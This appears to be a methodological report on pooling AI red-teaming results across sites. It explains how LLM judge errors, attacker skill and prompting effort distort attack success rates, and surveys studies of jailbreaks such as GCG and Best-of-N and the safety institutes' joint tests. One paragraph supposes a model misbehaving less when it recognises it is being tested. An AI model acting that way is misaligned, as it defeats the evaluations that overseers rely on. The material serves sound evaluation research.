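The official's limit is 15%, and an odds ratio of 0.375 can't show whether the model meets it. With the safeguard on, the model passes at the first site and fails at the other two. If the odds ratio holds for real attackers, the protected model will meet the limit only if they would succeed less than 32% of the time without the safeguard, so the official also needs to know that success rate.

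*Applying results from clinical trials* (Roberts and Prieto-Merino, 2014) recommends that doctors follow the same two steps, taking the risk ratio from the trial and the starting risk from the patient. The paper argues that the ratio reflects how a drug works in the body and so carries over to new patients, while the difference in risk depends on how ill the patients are.

This works well in medicine because hospitals record who dies, so doctors can often estimate a patient's starting risk. Roberts and Prieto-Merino used a large British registry of trauma patients to calculate how many deaths the drug could prevent. But nobody keeps a registry of attempts to misuse AI models, and criminals don't report failed attempts, so the red-team results themselves may be the best available evidence about the starting rate.

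The contrast also removes information that the official may need. If the third site has higher rates because its judge is too strict, removing that difference is an improvement. But if its attackers are better, its 36% rate indicates how often skilled criminals could succeed with the safeguard on. Sites should therefore publish the number of attempts and successes in each arm alongside the odds ratio, so the official can see both how much the safeguard helps and how often attacks still succeed.

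## How judges and testing effort create apparent heterogeneity

Two sites can test the same model on the same list of goals and still report different attack success rates, because their judges make different mistakes or because one site works harder to bring out unsafe behaviour.

### How judge errors change a reported rate

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Let α be the true attack success rate (this is a different α from the one used earlier to extrapolate to more attempts). As Chouldechova and colleagues show, a site should expect to report a rate of:

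TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose that two sites each collect 1,000 responses and that the true rate at both is 5%:

| | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's TPR | 90% | 70% |
| Judge's FPR | 1% | 6% |
| Unsafe responses flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Safe responses flagged, out of 950 | 9.5 | 57 |
| Reported rate | 5.5% | 9.2% |

These results give a Q of 10.4, a p-value of 0.001 and an I² of 90%, although the model behaved identically at both sites.

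The second judge catches fewer unsafe responses than the first but reports a higher rate. At a true rate of 5%, there are 19 safe responses for every unsafe one, so even a modest FPR produces many false alarms. Of the second site's 92 reported successes, 57 are false alarms. Even if every response were safe, this judge would report a rate of 6%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* when a judge's errors raise the reported rate and when they lower it. The errors cancel out when the true rate is FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is about 9% for the first judge and 17% for the second. A judge overstates true rates below that point and understates those above it, so the second judge would make a very safe model look worse than it is and a very unsafe one look better.

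A judge can create false differences even when it agrees closely with human raters, which is the evidence researchers often report in its defense. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement, and values above 0.8 usually count as "almost perfect". In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to a false positive in about 37% of tests where no real difference existed.

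### When errors hide a real difference

Judge errors can also cancel out a real difference. Suppose the true rate is 2% at one site and 6% at another, perhaps because the second site has better attackers. If the first site's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and the second site's has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%, the sites will report:

First site: 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%

Second site: 0.80 × 6% + 0.02 × 94% = 6.7%

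Q is almost zero and would probably stay small at any realistic sample size. With 1,000 responses at each site, the pooled 95% confidence interval runs from 5.6% to 7.8%, which excludes the first site's true rate. An official who took the large p-value as proof of agreement would miss that attacks succeed three times as often at one site as at the other.

### Why a control arm does not solve the problem

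Comparing a safeguard on and off within each site removes anything that adds the same amount to both arms. But judge errors also change the size of the difference. Subtracting the formula for one arm from the formula for the other gives:

reported reduction = (TPR − FPR) × true reduction

This multiplier is 0.89 for the judge with rates of 90% and 1%, and 0.64 for the judge with rates of 70% and 6%. Suppose that a safeguard lowers the true attack success rate from 40% to 10% at both sites:

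| | True value | Judge with TPR 90%, FPR 1% | Judge with TPR 70%, FPR 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard off | 40% | 36.6% | 31.6% |
| Safeguard on | 10% | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| Reduction | 30 points | 26.7 points | 19.2 points |
| Ratio of rates | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Odds ratio | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

With 1,000 attempts in each arm, a test for a treatment-by-site interaction would give a p-value of 0.003. The safeguard would seem to work much better at the first site, though its true effect is the same at both.

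Switching to a ratio doesn't help in this example, but it would if the judges never raised false alarms. A judge whose only error is missing unsafe responses shrinks both rates by the same proportion, so the ratio stays correct. False alarms push the ratio towards 1 because they raise the rate by a larger proportion in the arm with fewer real successes.

All of this assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates in both arms. A safeguard may change how a model writes, for example by causing more partial refusals, which may be harder to judge. The reported difference could then be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

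Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied a similar problem by asking six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Follow-up prompts then pressured the models in different ways, and an automatic scorer counted unsupported claims. The scorer looked good overall, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916 out of 1. But its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% after one kind of prompt to 33.3% after another. Some of that range could be chance, since there were only 48 responses per prompt.

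Crayton then compared the scorer with a separate language model on 300 matched cases. The scorer measured 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up expressing certainty than after a neutral one. The other model measured an increase of 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. No people labelled the responses, so the study is better evidence that the two judges disagree than that the scorer was wrong.

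Judges can disagree about an effect even when they score identical material. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had four AI systems and 15 counselling experts rate the same 18 simulated counselling sessions. AI counsellors had conducted the sessions under three conditions, which differed in the model or its instructions. For overall quality, the gaps between evaluators depended on the condition (p < 0.001), which is an interaction between treatment and evaluator. Some systems scored very consistently when they rated a session again, but this didn't ensure that their scores were closer to the experts' scores.

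The direction of an effect can also depend on the judge. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had several language models judge the same medical answers. Answers to questions lacking in detail were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor than answers to detailed questions according to one judge, but less likely according to another, and both differences were statistically significant. If two sites had each used a different one of these judges, an analyst would have seen a qualitative interaction. The judges were small models that agreed very little (average kappa 0.118), so stronger judges would probably do better.

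### Eight judges on identical responses

The best direct evidence on red-teaming comes from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which first reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see how researchers decide whether a response is harmful. Only 5 papers developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge.

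They then applied eight judges from this literature to the same 1,040 responses. Two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, had each responded to all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The attack, GCG, adds a computer-generated string of characters to each request. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and counted 48 successes.

The published counts of misses and false alarms are enough to calculate each judge's error rates:

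| Judge | TPR | FPR | Reported rate, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety classifier) | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation (a content filter) | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no stated criteria | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 79% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
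| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, stated criteria | 85% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 81% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Human labels | | | 4.6% |

For the individual models, the judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while the human labels gave 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

In the table, GPT-4o with the 1-to-5 scale counted 48 successes, the same as the human total, but only because its 16 false alarms offset the 16 real successes it missed. OpenAI Moderation came within a percentage point of the human rate while missing almost three quarters of the successes. Comparing a judge's overall rate with a human rate is therefore a poor check on the judge.

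The threshold for counting a score as a success also made a large difference. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more on the 1-to-5 scale counted, and 1.3% when only a 5 counted, as in some published work. Two sites could therefore use the same judge with the same instructions, get identical scores and still report success rates that differ more than threefold.

Changing the judge changed which model appeared weaker. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. If one site had reported 1.9% for Llama-3 and another had reported 7.7%, each from 520 responses, the ordinary chi-squared test would have given a p-value of about 0.00001.

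This happened because both judges' error rates depended on the model. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 successes against Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama-3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation raised 11 false alarms on Llama-2 and 34 on Llama-3, and 32 of those 34 were apparently refusals. Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can make their rates look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on two models that both have a true rate of 50%, but the rates measured with it are 46% and 60%.

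The ranking of attacks depended less on the judge when the difference between them was large. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that edits a model's internal workings to stop it refusing. It was far more successful than GCG under all eight judges, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points.

One person wrote and applied the study's labelling criterion, and others might have labelled some responses differently. The TPRs are imprecise because they are based on only 48 successes. For the HarmBench classifier, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 69%. The researchers used one list of English prompts, two old models and GPT-4o as the only language model judge, and they left a list of hazard categories out of Llama Guard's instructions. Newer judges may make fewer errors, but the study is good evidence that judges alone can produce differences of several points when true rates are low.

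### False alarms over many attempts

Judge errors matter more when a site makes many attempts at each goal and counts the model as failing if any response is flagged. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and these errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each. If the judge wrongly flags 6%, the model will appear to fail on about 95%. Two sites with the same attempt limit could therefore report very different failure rates because of a small difference between their judges.

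*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that this happens in practice. The researchers attacked four open models in five ways, used one judge to pick out responses that seemed harmful, and had people check 6,642 of them. By the published counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) of these harmful, though the paper's percentages for harmful and harmless seem to be swapped. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. In one comparison it looked the strongest, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

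The paper's title refers to its finding that four other judges did little better than chance. That figure applies only to responses that one judge had already rated harmful, rightly or wrongly, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary responses, most of which are clear refusals. The variation in judges' accuracy between attacks and models matters more for pooling, because it means a site can't assume a judge's published accuracy applies to its own tests.

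### How testing effort changes the result

Elicitation effort is the work that a site puts into prompts, tools and attempts to bring out a behaviour. The government institutes' joint pilot on Llama-3.1 405B included a good example, which appears in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The institutes ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, and deliberately prompted the model in different ways:

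| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, refined for this test | 82.7 |

The published margins are 0.4 points for the UK and 0.3 for the US. If these are standard errors, as they are for the maths test, the 9.4-point gap is about 19 times its standard error. The institutes had found and fixed faults in their code for the maths test, but here nobody had made a mistake. The UK and US institutes differed in both reasoning and instructions, and the scores don't show how much each contributed to the gap. As one response, the institutes tried reporting the range of scores across prompting strategies.

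Small changes to the attacker's instructions can also affect attacks. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied only these instructions and kept the attacking model, attack method and judge the same. They adapted instructions from five real red-teaming exercises to three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. The resulting 45 versions produced 22,500 attacks on five open models.

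Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. If two sites with these underlying rates made 1,000 attempts each, a homogeneity test would almost always find a difference. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, not much less than the 1.31 for a change in the target model.

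The apparent effects of examples and definitions are uncertain because these features came with the five original sets of instructions, and some other feature of those instructions could be responsible. The researchers did control the level of detail. Its average effect was small, with success rates between 16.1% and 18.3%, but it mattered more for some models. Against GLM-5.2, attackers told to cause physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for those given a narrower target. The attackers were all language models, so human testers might react differently to the same instructions.

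Human red-teamers vary in effort. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes sessions of about 45 minutes in which 20 people made 82 attempts. Some attempts took one message and others took 26. The study classed 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous, so the success rate is 63% if ambiguous cases count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

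Attackers' skill varies too. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of an AI safeguard, the 405 people invited to attack the system ranged from beginners to full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by finding flaws, though not all of them took part. Suppose full-timers succeed in 30% of attempts and beginners in 5%. The success rate would be 25% at a site where full-timers make 80% of the attempts and 10% at a site where they make 20%.

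A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra often showed such awareness in Apollo Research's tests. This doesn't prove that awareness changed the model's behaviour, but if it did, it could create a difference between sites. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises half of one site's tests and a tenth of another's, the sites will find rates of 5.5% and 9.1%. The two judges at the start of this section produced almost the same rates, and a homogeneity test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

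Only the judges' errors call for a correction, because a high rate from skilled attackers is accurate for attackers of that skill.

### Correcting for judge errors with a labelled sample

If people label a sample of the responses that a judge has scored, the site can estimate the judge's TPR and FPR. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives an estimate of the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

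This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes as the classic way to estimate prevalence with an imperfect test. For the first pair of sites, it gives (5.45% − 1%)/0.89 = 5% and (9.2% − 6%)/0.64 = 5%, so the apparent disagreement disappears.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the site only has estimates of the TPR and FPR. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as:

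[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here r is the reported rate, n is the number of responses behind it, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the labelled sample. Suppose that people at each site label another 200 responses, chosen at random, and that about 10 of them are unsafe. The standard errors would be:

| Estimate | First site | Second site |
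|---|---|---|
| Judge's reported rate, uncorrected | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest standard error but is wrong by 4.2 points at the second site. The corrected rate at that site is right on average, but less precise than an estimate from the 200 human labels alone. A homogeneity test on the two corrected rates would have 80% power only if the true difference were at least about 10 points.

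Prediction-powered inference, the method in the last row, starts from the human labels and adjusts their average. If the judge reports a higher rate on all the responses than on the labelled ones, the labelled sample was probably safer than the full set, and the method raises the estimate. The method gives more weight to a judge's results when they track the human labels closely. The 200 labels would give about as precise an estimate as 510 labels without a judge at the first site, and 250 at the second, according to a formula that Arawjo uses. Arawjo advises using a judge only if the squared correlation between its decisions and the human labels is at least 0.4. The squared correlation is 0.73 for the first judge and 0.23 for the second.

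Small labelled samples can make the Rogan–Gladen correction useless. When Crayton applied it to a difference of 11.3 points, using 48 labelled responses per prompt, the corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of made-up product recommendations, based one estimate of the judge's FPR on three labels. Three of the four corrected rates that used this estimate were below zero, which happens whenever the reported rate is lower than the estimated FPR.

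Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, on randomly chosen responses that were not used to tune the judge. Thirty labels are too few to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) when failures are rare. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 30 has about a one in five chance of containing none.

Borrowing a judge's error rates from another site or model saves work, but those rates may not apply to the new test. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction can remain valid when the labelled sample has a different mix of safe and unsafe responses from the test, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly unsafe. Wan and colleagues' results for the HarmBench classifier suggest that the errors can also depend on which model produced the response.

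Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that borrowing error rates can produce badly wrong results. Two language models answered biology questions, and other models judged whether the answers were correct. For one judge, TPR − FPR was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so small errors in it have large effects. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models reversed their order with high apparent confidence. A site should therefore label its own responses for every model, and for both arms of a safeguard trial.

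### When judges disagree about what counts as harm

A fair objection is that "true rate" assumes a correct answer about what is harmful. People disagree about harm, and a strict judge may have a different view from a lenient one. On this argument, correcting one judge to match another imposes one side's opinion.

Good evidence supports part of this objection. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers independently labelled 240 responses and then discussed their disagreements. They settled on a clear label of safe or harmful for only 132, and the other 108 remained ambiguous or partly compliant. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the share without a clear label would be lower in an ordinary evaluation.

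Careful researchers also define harmful responses differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Wan and colleagues used the same rule for serious requests such as weapons or hacking, but for fake news they required that the text could plausibly cause harm. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody, and neither view is obviously wrong.

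But many judge decisions are wrong under any sensible definition. OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs, and no reasonable definition of harm would count a refusal to help build a bomb as a successful attack. If the people who wrote a site's definition would reject the judge's decision after reading the response, the judge has made an error and the site should correct it. TPR and FPR are always relative to a definition, so a site can measure them without claiming that its definition is the only reasonable one. Lee and colleagues' method likewise assumes that the human raters agree or have a rule for settling disagreements.

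Human labels can be wrong too. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept a false claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Sites should therefore choose annotators with relevant knowledge and report how often those annotators disagreed with each other.

If sites define success differently, reporting a separate rate for each definition is better than averaging the sites' rates. In the malware example, suppose that 8 of site C's 20 successes were half-finished programs. C's rate would be 12% if only working programs count and 20% if half-finished ones do too. The first is below the official's limit of 15% and the second is above it, so the official has to decide which definition the limit was meant for.

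## Study designs that separate evaluators from the model

Suppose the official's three sites agree on what counts as working malware but report attack success rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. Two explanations fit site C's 20%. Its attackers may succeed in 20% of attempts, with a judge that makes no errors. Or they may succeed in only 10%, like site A's, with a judge that catches every unsafe response but also flags 11% of the safe ones, which adds about 10 percentage points. Running ten thousand more attempts at site C would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same rate.

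Site C's judge scores only site C's transcripts, the records of what the site's testers and the model wrote, so any effect peculiar to that judge is mixed with the effects of site C's prompts, effort and model configuration. If each site runs only its own procedure, once, on one model, no analysis can separate these effects, which statisticians call an identification problem.

Government institutes ran into this problem in a joint exercise in 2025. Korea's institute gave fraud tasks to smaller and larger versions of several open models, with other language models as the only judges. The larger versions mostly behaved more safely, but one did worse than its smaller version. The cause is unknown. According to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the judges may have mislabelled some responses, or size may have affected how the model carried out tasks and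 how often it refused them.

### Four designs that break the link

| Design | What it isolates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge scores every site's transcripts | Differences between judges | Extra scoring, and the risk of sharing dangerous transcripts |
| Every site runs the same prompts, and one judge scores them all | Differences in settings, tools and model configuration | Extra runs, and less time for each site's own ideas |
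| Every site tests the same reference model | The combined effect of a site's judge, prompts and effort | Up to twice as much testing |
| Each site repeats its own test | Chance variation between runs | Little for automated tests, a lot for human teams |

Rescoring is usually the best place to start because it needs no new tests. The official's sites made 700 attempts, so if three judges each scored every attempt, they would make 2,100 decisions instead of 700. If the transcripts contain working malware, the sites can exchange their judging programs and instructions instead of the transcripts.

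A shared list of prompts is most useful when each site also runs its own list. If site C finds a rate of 12% with the shared list and 20% with its own, using the same judge for both, its choice of prompts probably explains most of the difference. This comparison works less well for human red-teamers, because they adapt each message to the model's last reply and so never repeat a test exactly.

A reference model has to stay the same, which favours open models that every site can download. It also has to fail some of the time, because a model that refuses everything would make all sites look alike. Differences between sites must also carry over from the reference model to the new one, which is harder to ensure, and the 2025 exercise gives reason to doubt that they will. On one set of hacking tasks, Model E's average score fell by 39% as the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness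 of a model's output, rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F was much less sensitive. (The report's key findings and a summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, attribute the decline to Model F, but the detailed analysis consistently names Model E.) If sites used different temperatures, a reference model like F would score about the same at each site, even though a model like E could score very differently.

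Repeated runs show how much of the variation is due to chance. In the same exercise, Model F had mixed results on 45 of 79 tasks, solving each on some attempts and failing it on others. The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts at each task but changed little over the next five.

### A table of sites and judges

Suppose that the official's sites exchange transcripts, and each site's judge scores all of them:

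| Transcripts from | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A (400 attempts) | 10% | 15% | 17% | 14% |
| Site B (200 attempts) | 10% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Site C (100 attempts) | 13% | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Average | 11% | 15% | 19% | 15% |

The published results of 10%, 15% and 20% run diagonally from the top left. Judge C's average is 8 points higher than judge A's on the same transcripts, and site C's average is 2 points higher than site A's with the same judges. So judges account for 8 points of the published 10-point gap, and the transcripts account for 2. Swapping the rows and columns would leave the published results unchanged, but the transcripts would then account for 8 of the 10 points.

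An analyst can summarise the table as variance components, the amounts of variance that come from each source. The first step is to calculate the variance that the site and judge averages don't explain. Site A's average is 1 point below the overall 15% and judge B's is exactly 15%, so their shared cell should be 14%, but it is 15%, a difference of 1 point. Six of the nine cells are off by 1 point, so the squared differences add up to 6. Dividing by the (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 degrees of freedom gives a leftover variance of 1.5.

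The judges' averages of 11%, 15% and 19% have a variance of 16. Each is an average of three cells, so subtracting 0.5, a third of the leftover variance, leaves 15.5. The sites' averages have a variance of 1, and the same subtraction leaves 0.5.

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 15.5 | 3.9 points |
| Site | 0.5 | 0.7 points |
| Leftover | 1.5 | 1.2 points |

Judges account for 89% of the total, but the small figure for sites doesn't prove that the testers were equally good. All the judges read the same transcripts, so chance variation in what the model wrote shows up as a difference between sites. With only 100 attempts at site C, the standard error of the 2-point gap between A and C is about 4 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from −6 to +10.

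The judge component is uncertain for a different reason, because a sample of three judges gives little information about how much judges vary in general. A 95% interval for the standard deviation across judges would run from about 2 points to more than 25.

### A mixed model for sites, judges and prompts

Averages discard information about individual prompts. A mixed model uses every decision by every judge:

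log odds of a flag = μ + site + judge + prompt + (site × judge) + (site × prompt) + (judge × prompt) + response

Here μ is the overall average. Each of the other terms follows a bell curve with its own variance, which the software estimates.

| Term | What a large variance means |
|---|---|
| Site | Some sites get more successes whatever the judge or prompt |
| Judge | Some judges are stricter about everything |
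| Prompt | Some goals are easier to achieve |
| Site × judge | A judge is unusually strict or lenient with one site's transcripts |
| Site × prompt | A site is unusually good or bad at particular goals |
| Judge × prompt | Judges disagree about particular kinds of request |
| Response | The model's response to the same prompt varies by chance |

How a judge's strictness varies by topic can matter as much as its general strictness. When Canada's institute checked two automated judges on tasks in Farsi, one was too lenient in 65% of its disagreements with people about fraud, but too strict in 56% of those about sensitive information. A single correction for leniency would have worsened its errors on sensitive information.

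Each site has to run each prompt more than once to separate the site × prompt term from the response term. If the sites also test a reference model, the analyst can add terms for the model and for site × model. The site × model term measures how much the differences between sites change from one model to another.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that UK AISI has released for models of this kind. The software is Bayesian, so the analyst begins with a prior, a statement of how plausible different values are, and the software updates it with the data. It also uses partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and further when the group has little data. Site C's rate, based on 100 attempts, would generally move more than site A's, based on 400.

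In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average across all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES instead puts the model's overall performance midway between its performance on the two subjects. In the same way, it could stop a site with thousands of automated attempts from dominating an overall attack success rate.

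The examples concern models, subjects, questions and repeated attempts, but an analyst could add terms for sites and judges. With only three sites, the analyst would then have to choose the prior carefully. In the Claude example, the prior gave a 95% probability that the standard deviation between subjects was below about 0.2 on the log odds scale, but thousands of answers easily outweighed it. For the official's sites, using the same prior would mean assuming that a site's odds typically differ from the average by less than about 22%, although site C's reported odds are 2.25 times site A's.

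If each judge scored only its own site's transcripts, the software can't separate site effects from judge effects. It would still print an estimate for each, but the division between them would come from the priors.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two results as equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. This is a bad rule for comparing sites. A site with 2 successes in 10 attempts would have an interval from roughly 6% to 52%, which contains site A's interval, but ten attempts are too few to show that the two sites agree.

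### Fixed evaluators or a sample of evaluators

Variance components can also help evaluators plan a study. Language testers have long used them this way in generalizability theory, which estimates how well a score would hold up under other acceptable conditions. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the theory to language models used as judges. The data are artificial, so the numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence about real judges. Three models scored 120 short texts, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination.

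Repeated runs with one model and one wording agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Kishore then calculated how well the scores would generalise to other models and wordings:

| Wordings | Models | Runs | Scores per text | Generalizability (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
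| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Four scores from two models and two wordings were more useful than five from one model with one wording. A site with money for extra scoring would therefore usually do better to add another judge before running the same one again.

This coefficient measures whether the texts would keep the same order, so it is unaffected by a judge that is equally strict with all of them. That strictness matters to an official who applies a fixed limit of 15%. The dependability coefficient includes it as error and is lower, at 0.67 for a single score.

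Neither coefficient can detect a bias that all the judges share. Kishore built in a preference for longer texts, and only a comparison with human scores revealed it.

The analyst also has to decide whether to treat the evaluators as fixed, so that the conclusion applies only to them, or as random, meaning a sample from a larger group. Treating Kishore's three models as fixed raises the coefficient in the last row from 0.93 to 0.98 on the same data, but the result then applies only to scores from those three models.

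For the official, the average over all sites and judges is 15%. If the three judges are a sample of competent judges, their differences alone give this average a standard error of √(15.5/3), or 2.3 points. Nine judges with the same variance would reduce it to 1.3 points. If the judges are treated as fixed, they add no uncertainty, but 15% is then the average verdict of only these three. Treating them as fixed would be reasonable for a regulator that had adopted a particular panel and planned to use it for every model.

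Neither choice makes the average correct. If human labels showed that judge A was accurate and judge C raised many false alarms, the official should use judge A's 11%.

The same choice arises for sites. An official who wants to know what another skilled team would find has to treat three government institutes as a sample, even though they are not a random one, and accept the extra uncertainty.

### The second and third joint exercises

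The institutes that ran the 2024 pilot have since used parts of these designs. Their second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, held up in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, and institutes in several countries checked the responses in languages their staff knew. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments.

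Different people reviewed the responses in different languages, so a strict French reviewer could make a model look less safe in French. To check for this, the institutes examined cases where the verdict differed between English and another language. In over 80% of them, the model had responded differently. For the Korean prompt-injection test, annotators attributed 127 mismatches to different responses and 19 to different judgements. Even so, four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and the same reviewer sometimes gave a different verdict on a second reading.

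The automated judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of verdicts in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on less than 10% in the other languages. Most often, it accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. Japan's institute published detailed counts for 400 responses from each model:

| | Unacceptable according to people | Unacceptable according to the judge |
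|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 (20.3%) | 41 (10.3%) |
| Second model | 30 (7.5%) | 11 (2.8%) |

If one site had used these readers and another had used this judge, they would have reported 20% and 10% for the first model from identical transcripts, the same gap as between the official's sites C and A. The readers agreed with the judge on every response it flagged as unacceptable, so it apparently raised no false alarms. But the readers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them less willing to disagree.

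The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The network published the first results in July 2025. In one part, Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This time the exercise used two automated judges, and the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet. On average, one judge disagreed with the annotators about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. Hiding the verdicts may have contributed to the increase in disagreement, but the tasks, models and judges had changed too. The judges were more lenient than the annotators in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

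In the other part, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on hacking tasks. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and each institute then varied different settings. Seah and colleagues used HiBayES to estimate the effects:

| What changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| The set of tasks | The largest effect |
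| Higher temperature | Lower success for Model E, little change for Model F |
| Different instructions to the agent | No significant effect |
| Removing one tool | No significant effect |

A separate analysis found that doubling the token limit to 5 million made almost no difference, even though Model E had hit the original limit in 81% of its failures on the harder set of tasks. Model E just used the extra tokens to continue with approaches that weren't working.

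Methodological changes appeared to matter less here than in earlier exercises, which UK AISI says had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The agreed baseline is probably part of the reason. But the estimates were imprecise, and some effects may have been too small to detect. On the easier set of tasks, Model E succeeded 67.5% of the time with the original instructions and about 62% with each of two alternatives.

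The analysis also has an identification problem. Its statistical model has terms for the settings but none for the institute, and each institute varied different settings, so a difference between institutes could look like the effect of a setting. Adding a term for the institute, estimated from the baseline runs, would help separate the two.

The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026), the network's update from a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, announces guidance for evaluators and does not mention a fourth exercise.

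### How measurement laboratories compare themselves

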